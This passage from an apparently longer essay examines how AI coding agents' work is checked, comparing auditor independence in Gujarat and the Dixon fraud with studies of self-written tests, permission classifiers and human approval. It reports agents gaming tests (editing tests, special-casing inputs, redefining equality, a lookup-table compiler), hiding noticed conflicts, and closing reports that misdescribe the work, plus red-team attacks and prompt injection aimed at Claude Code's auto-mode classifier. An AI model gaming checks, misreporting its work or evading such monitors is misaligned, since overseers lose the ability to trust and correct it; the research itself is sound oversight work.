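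| Repeat measurements | None as a routine | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of readings, unannounced | A reputation for leniency still brings in business |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors whose readings match the repeats earn more | It can't exist without the repeat measurements |

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at some factories still under the old arrangement. This let Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings at the same factories.

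Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of factories in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found 19 per cent. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a narrow pass attracts less attention than a reading far below the limit. Across all pollutants, the colleges found that 55.7 per cent of readings met the standard, and the auditors' figure was 28.8 percentage points higher.

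The effect of the new arrangement is the change in this gap between reported and measured compliance:

(reported − measured)ₙₑᵥᵥ − (reported − measured)ₒₗd = 5.4 − 28.8 = −23.4 percentage points

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, but some misreporting remained. For airborne particles, auditors under the new arrangement still reported 39 per cent of factories as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the colleges' readings.

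Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at factories under the new arrangement than at factories that had hired them directly. Because the firms were the same, the difference can't be explained by better auditors joining the scheme. The result suggests that the terms on which auditors work strongly affect what they report, whatever their personal honesty.

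Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old arrangement, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved them for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old arrangement. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

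Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, so the whole 80 per cent can't be credited to taking the choice of auditor away from factories. When the accuracy bonus started, a year after the other changes, the pollution levels that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories and the existing trend. That comparison relies on timing rather than random assignment, but it suggests that independence alone didn't produce all of the improvement.

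### Records supplied by the person under audit

The Gujarat auditors could take their own samples, but financial auditors often work from documents, which may come from the person whose conduct is in question. In ACFE's survey, 39 per cent of frauds involved fabricated paper documents and 28 per cent fabricated electronic ones. Only 11 per cent involved no attempt at concealment. Although 83 per cent of the victims had outside auditors for their financial statements, those audits were the first to detect no more than 3 per cent of the frauds.

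Between 1990 and 2012, Rita Crundwell stole about $53.7 million from Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people where she was comptroller. According to federal prosecutors, she opened a bank account in the city's name that nobody else in the city government knew about. She moved public money into one of the city's real accounts, wrote cheques from there to the secret account, and spent the money on herself and her horse-breeding business. She created fake State of Illinois invoices to explain the payments.

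Dixon had outside auditors throughout the fraud. They worked for separate firms and had no part in the theft, so keeping the books and checking them were formally separate jobs. But the auditors accepted invoices Crundwell had made as evidence that the state was owed the money. Asking the state whether it had issued the invoices, or getting a list of the city's accounts directly from the bank, could have exposed the fraud.

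That is roughly how the theft came to light. While Crundwell was away in 2011, the city clerk covered some of her work and asked the bank for the city's statements. The bank included the secret account, which the clerk didn't recognise, and the mayor went to the FBI. Crundwell pleaded guilty in 2012. The city later reached settlements worth about $40 million with its former auditors and its bank.

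This case shows why mandatory holidays might help, although one case can't show how often this happens. A person who controls a set of records has to be there to keep other people from seeing them. In ACFE's survey, frauds by people who refused to take holidays had a median loss of $250,000, more than twice the overall median.

### What carries over to agents

The false invoices would have deceived Dixon's auditors whatever Crundwell's motives, and the same problem can arise without any dishonesty. If a reviewing agent sees only the test results and explanation that the builder supplies, it can't detect a mistake that affects both. In both cases, the remedy is to get the evidence from its source. The reviewing agent can run the tests itself or read a log that the surrounding system wrote.

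The Gujarat result on who appoints the checker probably carries over too, though for a different reason. A factory could look for a lenient auditor because auditors wanted its business. A reviewing instance doesn't need customers. But if the builder can keep starting new reviewers until one approves, it can get a bad change through even when every reviewer is trying to be accurate. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves a faulty change with probability p, independently of the others. After n attempts, the chance of at least one approval is:

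1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval in five independent attempts is about 41 per cent. The builder may keep trying without intending to deceive anyone, because it treats each rejection as an obstacle. Not letting the builder choose its reviewer prevents this, provided the gate also counts rejections.

Random repeat checks should also help. An organisation can have a person or another system re-examine a sample of approvals, measure how often the reviewer was wrong, and replace a reviewer that makes too many mistakes. This works even if the reviewer doesn't know or care about the checks.

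Deterrence is harder to carry over to AI agents. Auditors in Gujarat could lose income or their certification. In ACFE's cases, employers dismissed 68 per cent of the perpetrators and referred 54 per cent of the cases to law enforcement. An AI instance that stops running when its task ends has no job or reputation to lose. Developers can train a model not to approve bad work, but training corrects only the failures they notice, and it may not have the same effect as a person's fear of getting caught.

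The lack of a reputation also has an advantage. Much of the false reporting in Gujarat probably came from auditors' wish to be hired again, and an agent has no such wish unless its training or instructions create something like it. Independence might therefore achieve less for agents than it did for auditors, because agents have less of a conflict of interest to remove, though the experiment can't show how much less.

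AI agents may also lack people's reluctance to recruit an accomplice. An agent risks little by asking another instance to skip a check, and it may not think the request is improper. Even in people, this reluctance doesn't always prevent collusion, given the number of group frauds in ACFE's survey.

Dividing work among people also creates witnesses. Tips led to the detection of 43 per cent of ACFE's cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The clerk in Dixon knew the city well enough to notice an account that shouldn't have been there, though she wasn't an auditor and wasn't looking for fraud. An AI instance reviewing one code change with a short prompt is unlikely to notice something like that. To notice and report such a problem, it would need more of the surrounding records and a way to raise issues outside its assigned task.

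## Studies of tests that agents write for their own code

Researchers can rerun an agent's job as often as they like, whereas nobody can rerun the Dixon fraud with a different comptroller. In an experiment published in October 2026, Sion and April had one instance build a program, had both that instance and another write tests for it, and counted the faults that each one's tests caught. They registered their two main hypotheses before the runs began, which left them less room to pick a favourable comparison afterwards.

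### The builder's tests against a fresh instance's

The experiment used three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. Each had a specification of ten requirements and a few visible tests of ordinary cases. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote a program and its own tests, ran both sets of tests, and revised its work for up to five rounds. Five runs on each service produced 15 programs.

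Good tests fail when a program is wrong, so each service came with faulty versions to run the tests on. Each faulty version was a copy of a correct program with one small edit that the visible tests missed and a hidden set caught. Sion and April wrote the documents service and its 14 faults themselves. Because faults they invented might happen to suit their argument, they had two models from outside the study write the other services, with 17 and 15 faults. A set of tests gets credit for a fault if at least one test fails on the faulty version. Tests that also fail on the correct version get no credit, because otherwise a tester could get full marks by rejecting every program.

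The experiment had five conditions. In the first, the evidence was whatever tests the builder wrote. In the others, a separate instance, the verifier, wrote tests without seeing the builder's conversation, working in phase A, phase B or both. In phase A it saw the specification and the name of the component to test, but no code. In phase B it could also read the code, and it received up to six altered copies of the program that had passed the verifier's tests, so that it could add tests to catch them. A verifier that did both phases couldn't change its phase A tests after seeing the code.

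| Who wrote the tests | What the writer saw | Faults detected | Extra tokens per run | Correct programs blocked (of 15) | Blocked after rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification, visible tests, its own code | 85.1% | none | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh instance, phase A | Specification | 90.6% | 67,400 | 13 | 6 |
| Fresh instance, phase B | Specification and code | 93.7% | 76,400 | 11 | 6 |
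| Fresh instance, both phases | Specification, then code | 95.4% | 125,900 | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | Specification, then code | 85.1% | 69,800 | 4 | 0 |

Tokens are the word fragments that models process and generate, and providers usually charge by the token. The fresh instances in the middle three rows used the same model as the builder.

Most of the faults were easy. On 34 of the 46, the builder's tests and the two-phase verifier of the same model did equally well. The verifier did better on 11 and the builder on one. If neither had an advantage, a split at least this uneven among 12 faults would come up with probability

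2 × (1 + 12) / 2¹² ≈ 0.006

so luck is an unlikely explanation. Still, 12 faults are not many, and they all come from two services. On the loans service, the builder's tests and all three same-model verifiers caught the same 14 faults out of 15 in every run. Seven of the 11 faults that favoured the verifier belong to the booking service, which an outside model wrote, so the result doesn't rest on faults that Sion and April chose.

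The differences mostly follow the pattern described for idempotency keys, where the builder got a subtle interaction right but never tested it. In a second fault of this kind, the marker that records how far a user has paged through a list was tied to the login session instead of the user. The builder's tests caught neither fault in any of the five runs. The two-phase verifier, which used a fresh instance, did better but still missed them in four of the ten opportunities.

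It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from independence. The two-phase verifier used about 126,000 extra tokens on each run and saw which alterations its tests had missed. No condition had the builder try again with as many extra tokens and the same hints, which might have narrowed the difference. The phase A verifier is a fairer comparison because it saw neither the code nor the altered copies. It still detected 90.6 per cent of the faults, though it too did a second round of work that the builder didn't.

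Phase A, in which the verifier works from the specification alone, seems to be the more valuable phase. When one verifier did both phases, 27 of its 220 detections came only from phase A tests, seven came only from phase B tests, and 186 came from both. Phase A also led verifiers to ask about gaps in the specification. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents specification, including what "case-insensitive" means for letters outside the basic English alphabet and whether an idempotency key may be empty. Same-model verifiers that started without the code asked about the letters in seven runs out of ten and about the empty key in eight. Neither the builder nor the verifier that saw the code from the start ever asked about either point. Perhaps an agent that reads the code sees an answer there and doesn't notice that the specification left the question open. In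 the refund example, a tester who asks what "one refund per purchase" means could prevent a mistake that tests derived from the code would never reveal.

GPT-5.5 did no better as a verifier than the builder did with its own tests. It did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none. This is weak evidence against using a different company's model. The experiment used only one pair of models, so it can't separate the effect of a different provider from a difference in ability, and GPT-5.5 also used little more than half as many tokens.

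### Wrongful blocks and a faulty harness

Sion and April also considered a gate that would release a program only if it passed the visible tests and every test in the evidence. All 15 final programs were correct, so every block was a false denial, meaning that the gate stopped a legitimate action. Without any incorrect programs, the study couldn't measure whether such a gate stops bad releases, which is its main purpose. The builder's tests never caused a false denial, but the builder had kept revising until they passed.

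At first the gate looked almost useless because it blocked 14 of 15 correct programs based on the two-phase verifier's tests. Six of those 14 blocks came from a defect in the harness, the researchers' program for running the tests. Programmers often write one test that takes its input as a parameter and runs on a list of cases. The harness called such tests without any input, so they crashed on every program, including the correct one. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that had seemed invalid. One builder that received these failures had replied that the harness called the test functions without their arguments, and had left its program unchanged.

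After correcting the harness, Sion and April rescored the same evidence without rerunning any models. The two-phase verifier's lead in detection grew slightly, with 221 detections in 230 chances against the builder's 196. Its false denials fell from 14 to eight, which is still more than half.

Those blocks remain even though only 0.7 per cent of the verifier's tests were wrong. One wrong test is enough to block a release, so the chance of a wrongful block grows with the number of tests, just as a builder's chance of approval grows with the number of reviewers it tries. If each test independently had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, 70 tests would block about half of correct programs. Most of the wrong tests required something the specification left open, such as accepting passwords containing characters that a computer can't encode.

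Sion and April conclude that a person should see which tests the builder disputes and why, because nobody can resolve a dispute if the gate reports only "block". They also return failures to the builder as counterexamples, giving the input, the result and the broken requirement but not the test code. This stops the builder from fitting its program to the verifier's tests and lets the builder catch the verifier's mistakes. No program became incorrect because of a false counterexample.

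### Tests that contradict the specification

The builder in that experiment worked on small jobs with precise specifications, and it never fitted its code to the visible tests. Other researchers have put agents in situations where an honest agent would fail the check.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from two established programming benchmarks and uses a model to alter the tests so that they contradict the task descriptions. For example, if a function should return 4 for some input, the altered test requires 5. A harsher version includes both the original test and the altered one, so no ordinary program can pass both. Agents were told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so an honest agent fails every task and any pass counts as cheating.

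GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the altered tasks that came from repairs to real software projects, and 54 per cent in the harsher version. On small self-contained problems it passed only 2.9 per cent. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used more varied methods. Some of their programs checked for the test's input, some counted the test's calls so that they could return a different answer the second time, and some redefined equality so that every comparison came out true.

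Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions of work.

| Change | Effect on cheating | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Falls almost to zero | Agents solve fewer of the original tasks |
| Let agents read the tests but not edit them | Ends successful editing but not the other methods | Better than with hidden tests |
| Let agents resubmit after seeing failures | Average rises from 33% to 38% | Average success rises from 80% to 83% |
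| Let agents stop and report a faulty task | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | Small loss |
| Give the strictest instructions (small problems) | GPT-5 falls from 92% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% | No clear change |

Hiding the tests works almost by definition, because an agent can hardly satisfy a wrong test it doesn't know about. The effect of letting agents stop and report is more informative. It fits Matter's finding that agents invented fewer missing components when they had an accepted way to fail, although the option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1 than with the OpenAI models. Strict wording also has limits, since on the larger repair tasks GPT-5 still cheated 54 per cent of the time under strict instructions, compared with 66 per cent under looser ones.

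A second model that read the agent's transcript detected 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on small problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger repairs, where the transcripts are harder to follow.

These models are now old, but Ozer and Nti (2026) tested the idea again with newer ones in the autumn of 2026, in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 small tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. One task asked for a function that recognises palindromes and ignores punctuation, but the contradictory test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Each model attempted every task under six conditions, for a total of 120 attempts per model.

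Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent. Of two models that Ozer and Nti added later, one cheated in 69 per cent of attempts and the other in all of them. The behaviour therefore still occurs in newer models, and its frequency depends heavily on the choice of model. Asking a model about its conduct doesn't help much, since GPT-5.6 never said it would take a shortcut in an earlier part of the study.

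"Cheating" may be too harsh a word for some of this behaviour. The agents were told to implement the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. An agent that special-cases one input has arguably obeyed the second instruction at the expense of the first. Ozer and Nti tested this by adding a sentence that gave the specification priority over any test that contradicted it. All seven models then stopped cheating, with no cases in 280 attempts. Telling the agents that a human auditor would review every file change had no clear effect.

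I would be wrong to treat the whole result as a misunderstanding, however.

GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek identified the conflict in their reasoning 95 per cent of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27 per cent of the time. However the models interpreted the instructions, the user received a passing result, usually without a clear warning.

Evidence from outside software testing also gives little reason to expect steady improvement. *CheatBench* (2026) plants clues that lead to reference answers in tasks such as creative writing and protein design. Newer, more capable models such as GPT-6 Astra found more of the clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and acted on more of those they found.

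### When the agent can keep running the tests

Contradictory tests are rare in practice. More often, the tests are correct but incomplete, and the agent can run them without limit.

In Zhao and colleagues' SpecBench, one agent's final "compiler" was a lookup table that passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The agent worked inside a search program that kept several versions and developed the one with the best visible score. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search program discarded it in favour of the lookup table. Even if an agent cheats only occasionally, a process that generates many candidates and keeps the top scorer will tend to select and ship the ones that cheat.

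Deliberate tricks like this were uncommon. More often an agent built each feature separately, and the features didn't work together. One database program handled joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups well enough to pass every visible test, but it passed only 35 per cent of the hidden tests, which combined those features in one query.

Zhao and colleagues tried to narrow the gap between visible and hidden test scores by also showing the agent tests of features in combination. The gap fell from 35 percentage points to nine on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. Better tests seem to help an agent that could do the work but hadn't noticed it was needed, and to do little for one that finds the work too hard. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the gaps may differ for newer models.

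In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) kept the source code of their tests secret but still had problems. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild an existing web component, an interactive data table, as a reusable library for a different framework. A set of 222 tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. The tests had to run on a demonstration page because a library does nothing until a program uses it. In some runs the agent could start the tests at any time, but it saw only each test's name and whether the test passed.

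| Model and access to the tests | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no access | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, access with a warning that the tests are not the goal | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, access without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5, no access | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5, access with the warning | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
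| GPT-5.5, access without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Agents without access to the tests delivered real but unfinished libraries, while those with access passed nearly all the tests. In seven of the 12 runs with access, however, at least part of the tested behaviour was in the demonstration page and not in the library. In the run that scored 161, the agent never used the tests and delivered a working library.

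To confirm the bypass, Ma and colleagues replaced library functions with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, so the library's resizing code was not being used. The same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail in a Claude run. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file instead of a library, though its closing report described reusable components.

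The agents also stopped writing their own tests. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without access but none in its six runs with access, apparently because somebody else's tests already defined success.

Eighteen runs on one task can't show how common this is, and Ma and colleagues don't claim they do. But the tests were accurate, they came from someone other than the builder, and the agent couldn't read them, yet they didn't measure whether the agent had built the reusable library that was requested, only how the table behaved. An organisation that separates the producer of its tests from the builder still has to ask what those tests leave out, and it should keep some checks that the builder can't run in advance.

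### Agents' tests in public projects

Researchers choose the tasks in experiments like these. Public code repositories show what agents write in ordinary use, but comparisons based on them are much less controlled.

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 sets of changes to test files from pull requests that five coding agents opened up to July 2025. They looked for each test's oracle, its statement of the correct result, and found a weak oracle or none in 80.2 per cent of cases. Without an oracle, a test of refund code may pass as long as the code doesn't crash, even if it refunds the wrong amount.

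That figure overstates the problem somewhat. When an agent edits an existing file, the changed lines may contain no oracle because the file already has one. For newly created files, the share with a strong oracle ranged from 18 per cent for OpenAI's Codex to 67 per cent for Claude Code. The definition of "weak" is also broad, and includes tests that only check whether something is true or false. A test that the shop refused the second refund could take that form. Banik and colleagues counted checks by kind and couldn't tell whether they were right, so a "strong" oracle may still compare the result with the wrong value.

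They also did not compare agents with people. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Testing with Coding Agents*, using 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. They compared agent-supported and human pull requests within the same project, because projects that use agents may already have had different testing habits. The tests were similar in most respects, but new tests from agent-supported work were more likely to contain an oracle, with odds 1.71 times as high. In the 95 projects they could build and run, they found no difference in how much of the changed code the tests exercised.

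These results are more favourable than those of Banik and colleagues, but both may be accurate. Milanese and colleagues looked at whole test functions, accepted almost any explicit check as an oracle, and included work up to April 2026. Their agent-supported group also includes code that people helped to write. The clearer difference was that agent-supported pull requests added tests more often than human ones of the same size, and modified or deleted existing tests less often. Tests that accumulate without revision could eventually become a burden, but this pattern also means that agents weren't generally getting changes through by removing tests that would have blocked them.

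Agents also seem more likely to add mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as a database or payment service. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found that 36 per cent of agents' changes to tests added mocks, compared with 26 per cent of other changes to tests. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but if the shop's agent writes a mock payment service that recognises idempotency keys, the refund tests will pass even if the real service ignores the keys. The agent has then supplied its own assumption as evidence, much as Crundwell supplied her own invoices. The study counted mocks but did not assess whether each one was appropriate.

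### Speed-ups that the tests didn't check

Counting oracles does little to show whether a particular test supports a particular claim. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. Agents changed tests in 37 per cent of them, but only 11 per cent included any test or benchmark of performance.

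They then ran 30 merged changes that included altered tests. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered less, and nine showed no significant gain or made performance worse. In 28 cases they could also run the altered tests on the old, slow code. Every test passed in 17 of these, so the tests would have passed even if the agent had changed nothing.

When an agent is speeding up a program, a test that passes on both the old and new code isn't necessarily a bad one, because both versions should give the same answers. Such a test can show that the agent broke nothing, but not that it made the program faster. Tests that measure time can also be uninformative. One allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that the old code completed in about 41 microseconds, so the program could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

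The tests did not reliably protect against breakage either. Qi and colleagues generated further tests and found that 14 of the 30 changes altered the program's behaviour in ways the agent had not mentioned. In ten of those, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs within its intended use. One change to a permission check let a failed condition on one role override a permission that another role had granted. None of the agents' own tests covered the affected inputs.

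The sample is small, and Qi and colleagues chose changes that they could run, so the proportions may not hold for other work. But maintainers had merged all 30 changes. Across the larger collection, maintainers merged 55 per cent of pull requests with altered tests and 58 per cent of those without. The project's record of accepting agents' work predicted merging much better than whether tests were altered. In these projects, maintainers don't seem to have treated the agent's tests as strong evidence, and they may have been right.

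When an agent repairs faulty behaviour, a gate can easily check its new tests by running them on the old code. Any that pass there should not count as evidence of the repair. In the refund example, at least one new test should fail on the old website, which sends two refunds, and pass on the new one. This check works even if the builder wrote the test, but it would not catch a misreading shared by the test and the code, because a test for the wrong rule can also fail before the change and pass after it.

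### Why builders should still write tests

Agents can still benefit from testing their own code. A test takes seconds to run and can reveal a mistake while the builder still has the relevant code in its context. If the builder had to wait for a separate verifier to find every mistake, it might write much more code that depends on the mistake first. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, feedback from failed tests raised honest success. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, it took agents from unfinished to nearly complete behaviour, even when they put the code in the wrong place.

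Those gains came from tests that the agents hadn't written, and the evidence for self-written tests is weaker. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines 5,000 attempts to fix reported problems in real Python projects. GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4 per cent of its attempts and solved 71.8 per cent of the problems, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6 per cent and solved 63.4 per cent.

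Models differ in many ways besides their testing habits, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions to four of them, encouraging some to write tests and discouraging others. The number of problems solved out of 500 changed by at most 13 for any model, and none of the changes was statistically significant, though the amount of computation changed substantially for three models. These results don't show that self-written tests are worthless, because the projects already had tests that the agents could run, and an agent told not to create test files can still try out its code in other ways.

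The test files contained more commands to print a value than checks that a value was correct. This suggests that agents often use them to see what the program does, as a programmer might while tracking down a fault. That can be useful, but the resulting files look like tests while verifying very little.

Sion and April propose that organisations use the builder's tests during development but not as evidence for release. The builder still gets fast feedback, and somebody else supplies the tests that a change must pass before release. This seems right for changes that could do serious harm, but organisations can still keep the builder's tests. They caught 85 per cent of the planted faults in Sion and April's experiment, and they can catch faults when somebody changes the code later.

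A failure in the builder's own tests is also much stronger evidence of a fault than a pass is of correct code, because the builder has every reason to make its tests pass. The shop could therefore let any of the builder's tests block a refund change, but allow the change to go live only if it passes tests that a fresh instance wrote from the refund policy.

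## Experiments on who should approve an agent's actions

A gate at release comes too late to prevent some kinds of damage. While repairing the refund fault, the shop's agent may try to install a package, delete old files or restart a service, and any of these can go wrong before a test runs. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, describes several ways to handle such actions. In Manual mode, the agent asks the user for permission before most actions that change something. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, allows or blocks the action. In bypass mode, almost every action runs immediately, so the agent is effectively approving its own actions.

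### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

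Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The human refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. This decline is usually called approval fatigue. People who keep clicking "approve" stop reading what they approve.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other figures can be calculated by subtraction.

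| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but 5 per cent of those it let through, so they weren't making up for what it missed.

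The testers had no code of their own at risk, and they could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. An engineer with a live customer database open would probably be more careful. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic was also assessing its own product. The published results don't include how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

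Still, both approvers faced the same commands. Even if real engineers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch fewer than half as many as auto mode did.

### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. On its own, this is weak evidence of how carefully they read them, since a careful reader would also approve nearly all the prompts if nearly all were harmless. Claude can also present a plan of its intended work before it starts, and Anthropic contrasts the approval rate for prompts with the 39 per cent of plans that users reject. Users seem to engage more with plans, but rejecting one is also the normal way to revise it, because the menu's option for saying no invites the user to tell Claude what to change.

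Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Without an automated check, then, many users would realistically have no check on the agent's actions.

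Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

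Auto mode was still optional, not randomly assigned, so the users who chose it may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions at about 2.6 times the rate of sessions in the other mode, the overall rate of serious harm would be the same in both.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has also tested the classifier. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that the classifier had missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Over both sets together, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7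 per cent. This result is slightly too favourable because Anthropic had used one of the sets to guide its changes. The attacks were also designed to defeat the classifier, so its miss rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or file to redirect the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded in bypass mode, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks and the classifier had little to stop. The separate check mattered more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time when the model had full access and 6 per cent with OpenAI's automated review.

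Willison accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompting, but he points to the 11 per cent of dangerous commands it allowed and wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could stop an attack in which a package's instructions tell the agent to download files with a malicious tool before running the tests. That command looks like ordinary preparation to a checker.

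### People with fewer prompts or more time

The testers' 13.6 per cent isn't a fixed limit on human attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions in plain language. Eleven served the day's goals, and seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

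| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The person writes four standing rules beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who decided on every action blocked well over half of the unrequested ones. They had only 18 decisions to make and could understand each description. Some of their approvals were defensible. The unrequested action they approved most often, at 88 per cent, was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might welcome. They blocked about 68 per cent of the other unrequested actions.

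In the second arrangement, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, along with three of the 11 legitimate ones. People then approved nearly half of the unrequested actions. A separate model that only refers suspect actions to a person can't stop the ones that person approves. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, but also three legitimate ones.

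Fatigue is one explanation for weak answers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that refers 500 actions a day to a human reviewer can be less safe than one that refers five, because routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. Yan's results suggest that the number of prompts isn't the only factor. People with standing rules saw fewer prompts than those who decided everything, yet they approved more of the overreach. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them anyway. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, but Yan didn't test this. The comparison is also imperfect because Yan recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group later.

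Even people who try to check can miss a defect. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants resolved 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

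Confidence is therefore of little use to an organisation deciding which approvals to trust. Time spent is a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though finding a defect also creates more work. Programming skill seemed to help, but experience with AI agents didn't.

Reviewers may briefly pay more attention after a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but if the pattern is real, reviewers will tend to be inattentive when an agent usually succeeds.

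### When the request leaves its limits open

The command that Anthropic's testers and classifier judged was plainly dangerous. With many harmful commands, the danger depends on what the user meant. A user who tells an agent to "delete the old test results" might mean their own results or everybody's, and the command that deletes a colleague's files can look exactly like the one that deletes the user's.

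Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. It let through 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. This was partly because auto mode lets an agent edit files inside its project without the classifier checking the edits, and 36.8 per cent of all the actions that changed something took that route. The classifier also missed 70 per cent of the unauthorised actions that it did evaluate, and blocked 32 per cent of the legitimate ones.

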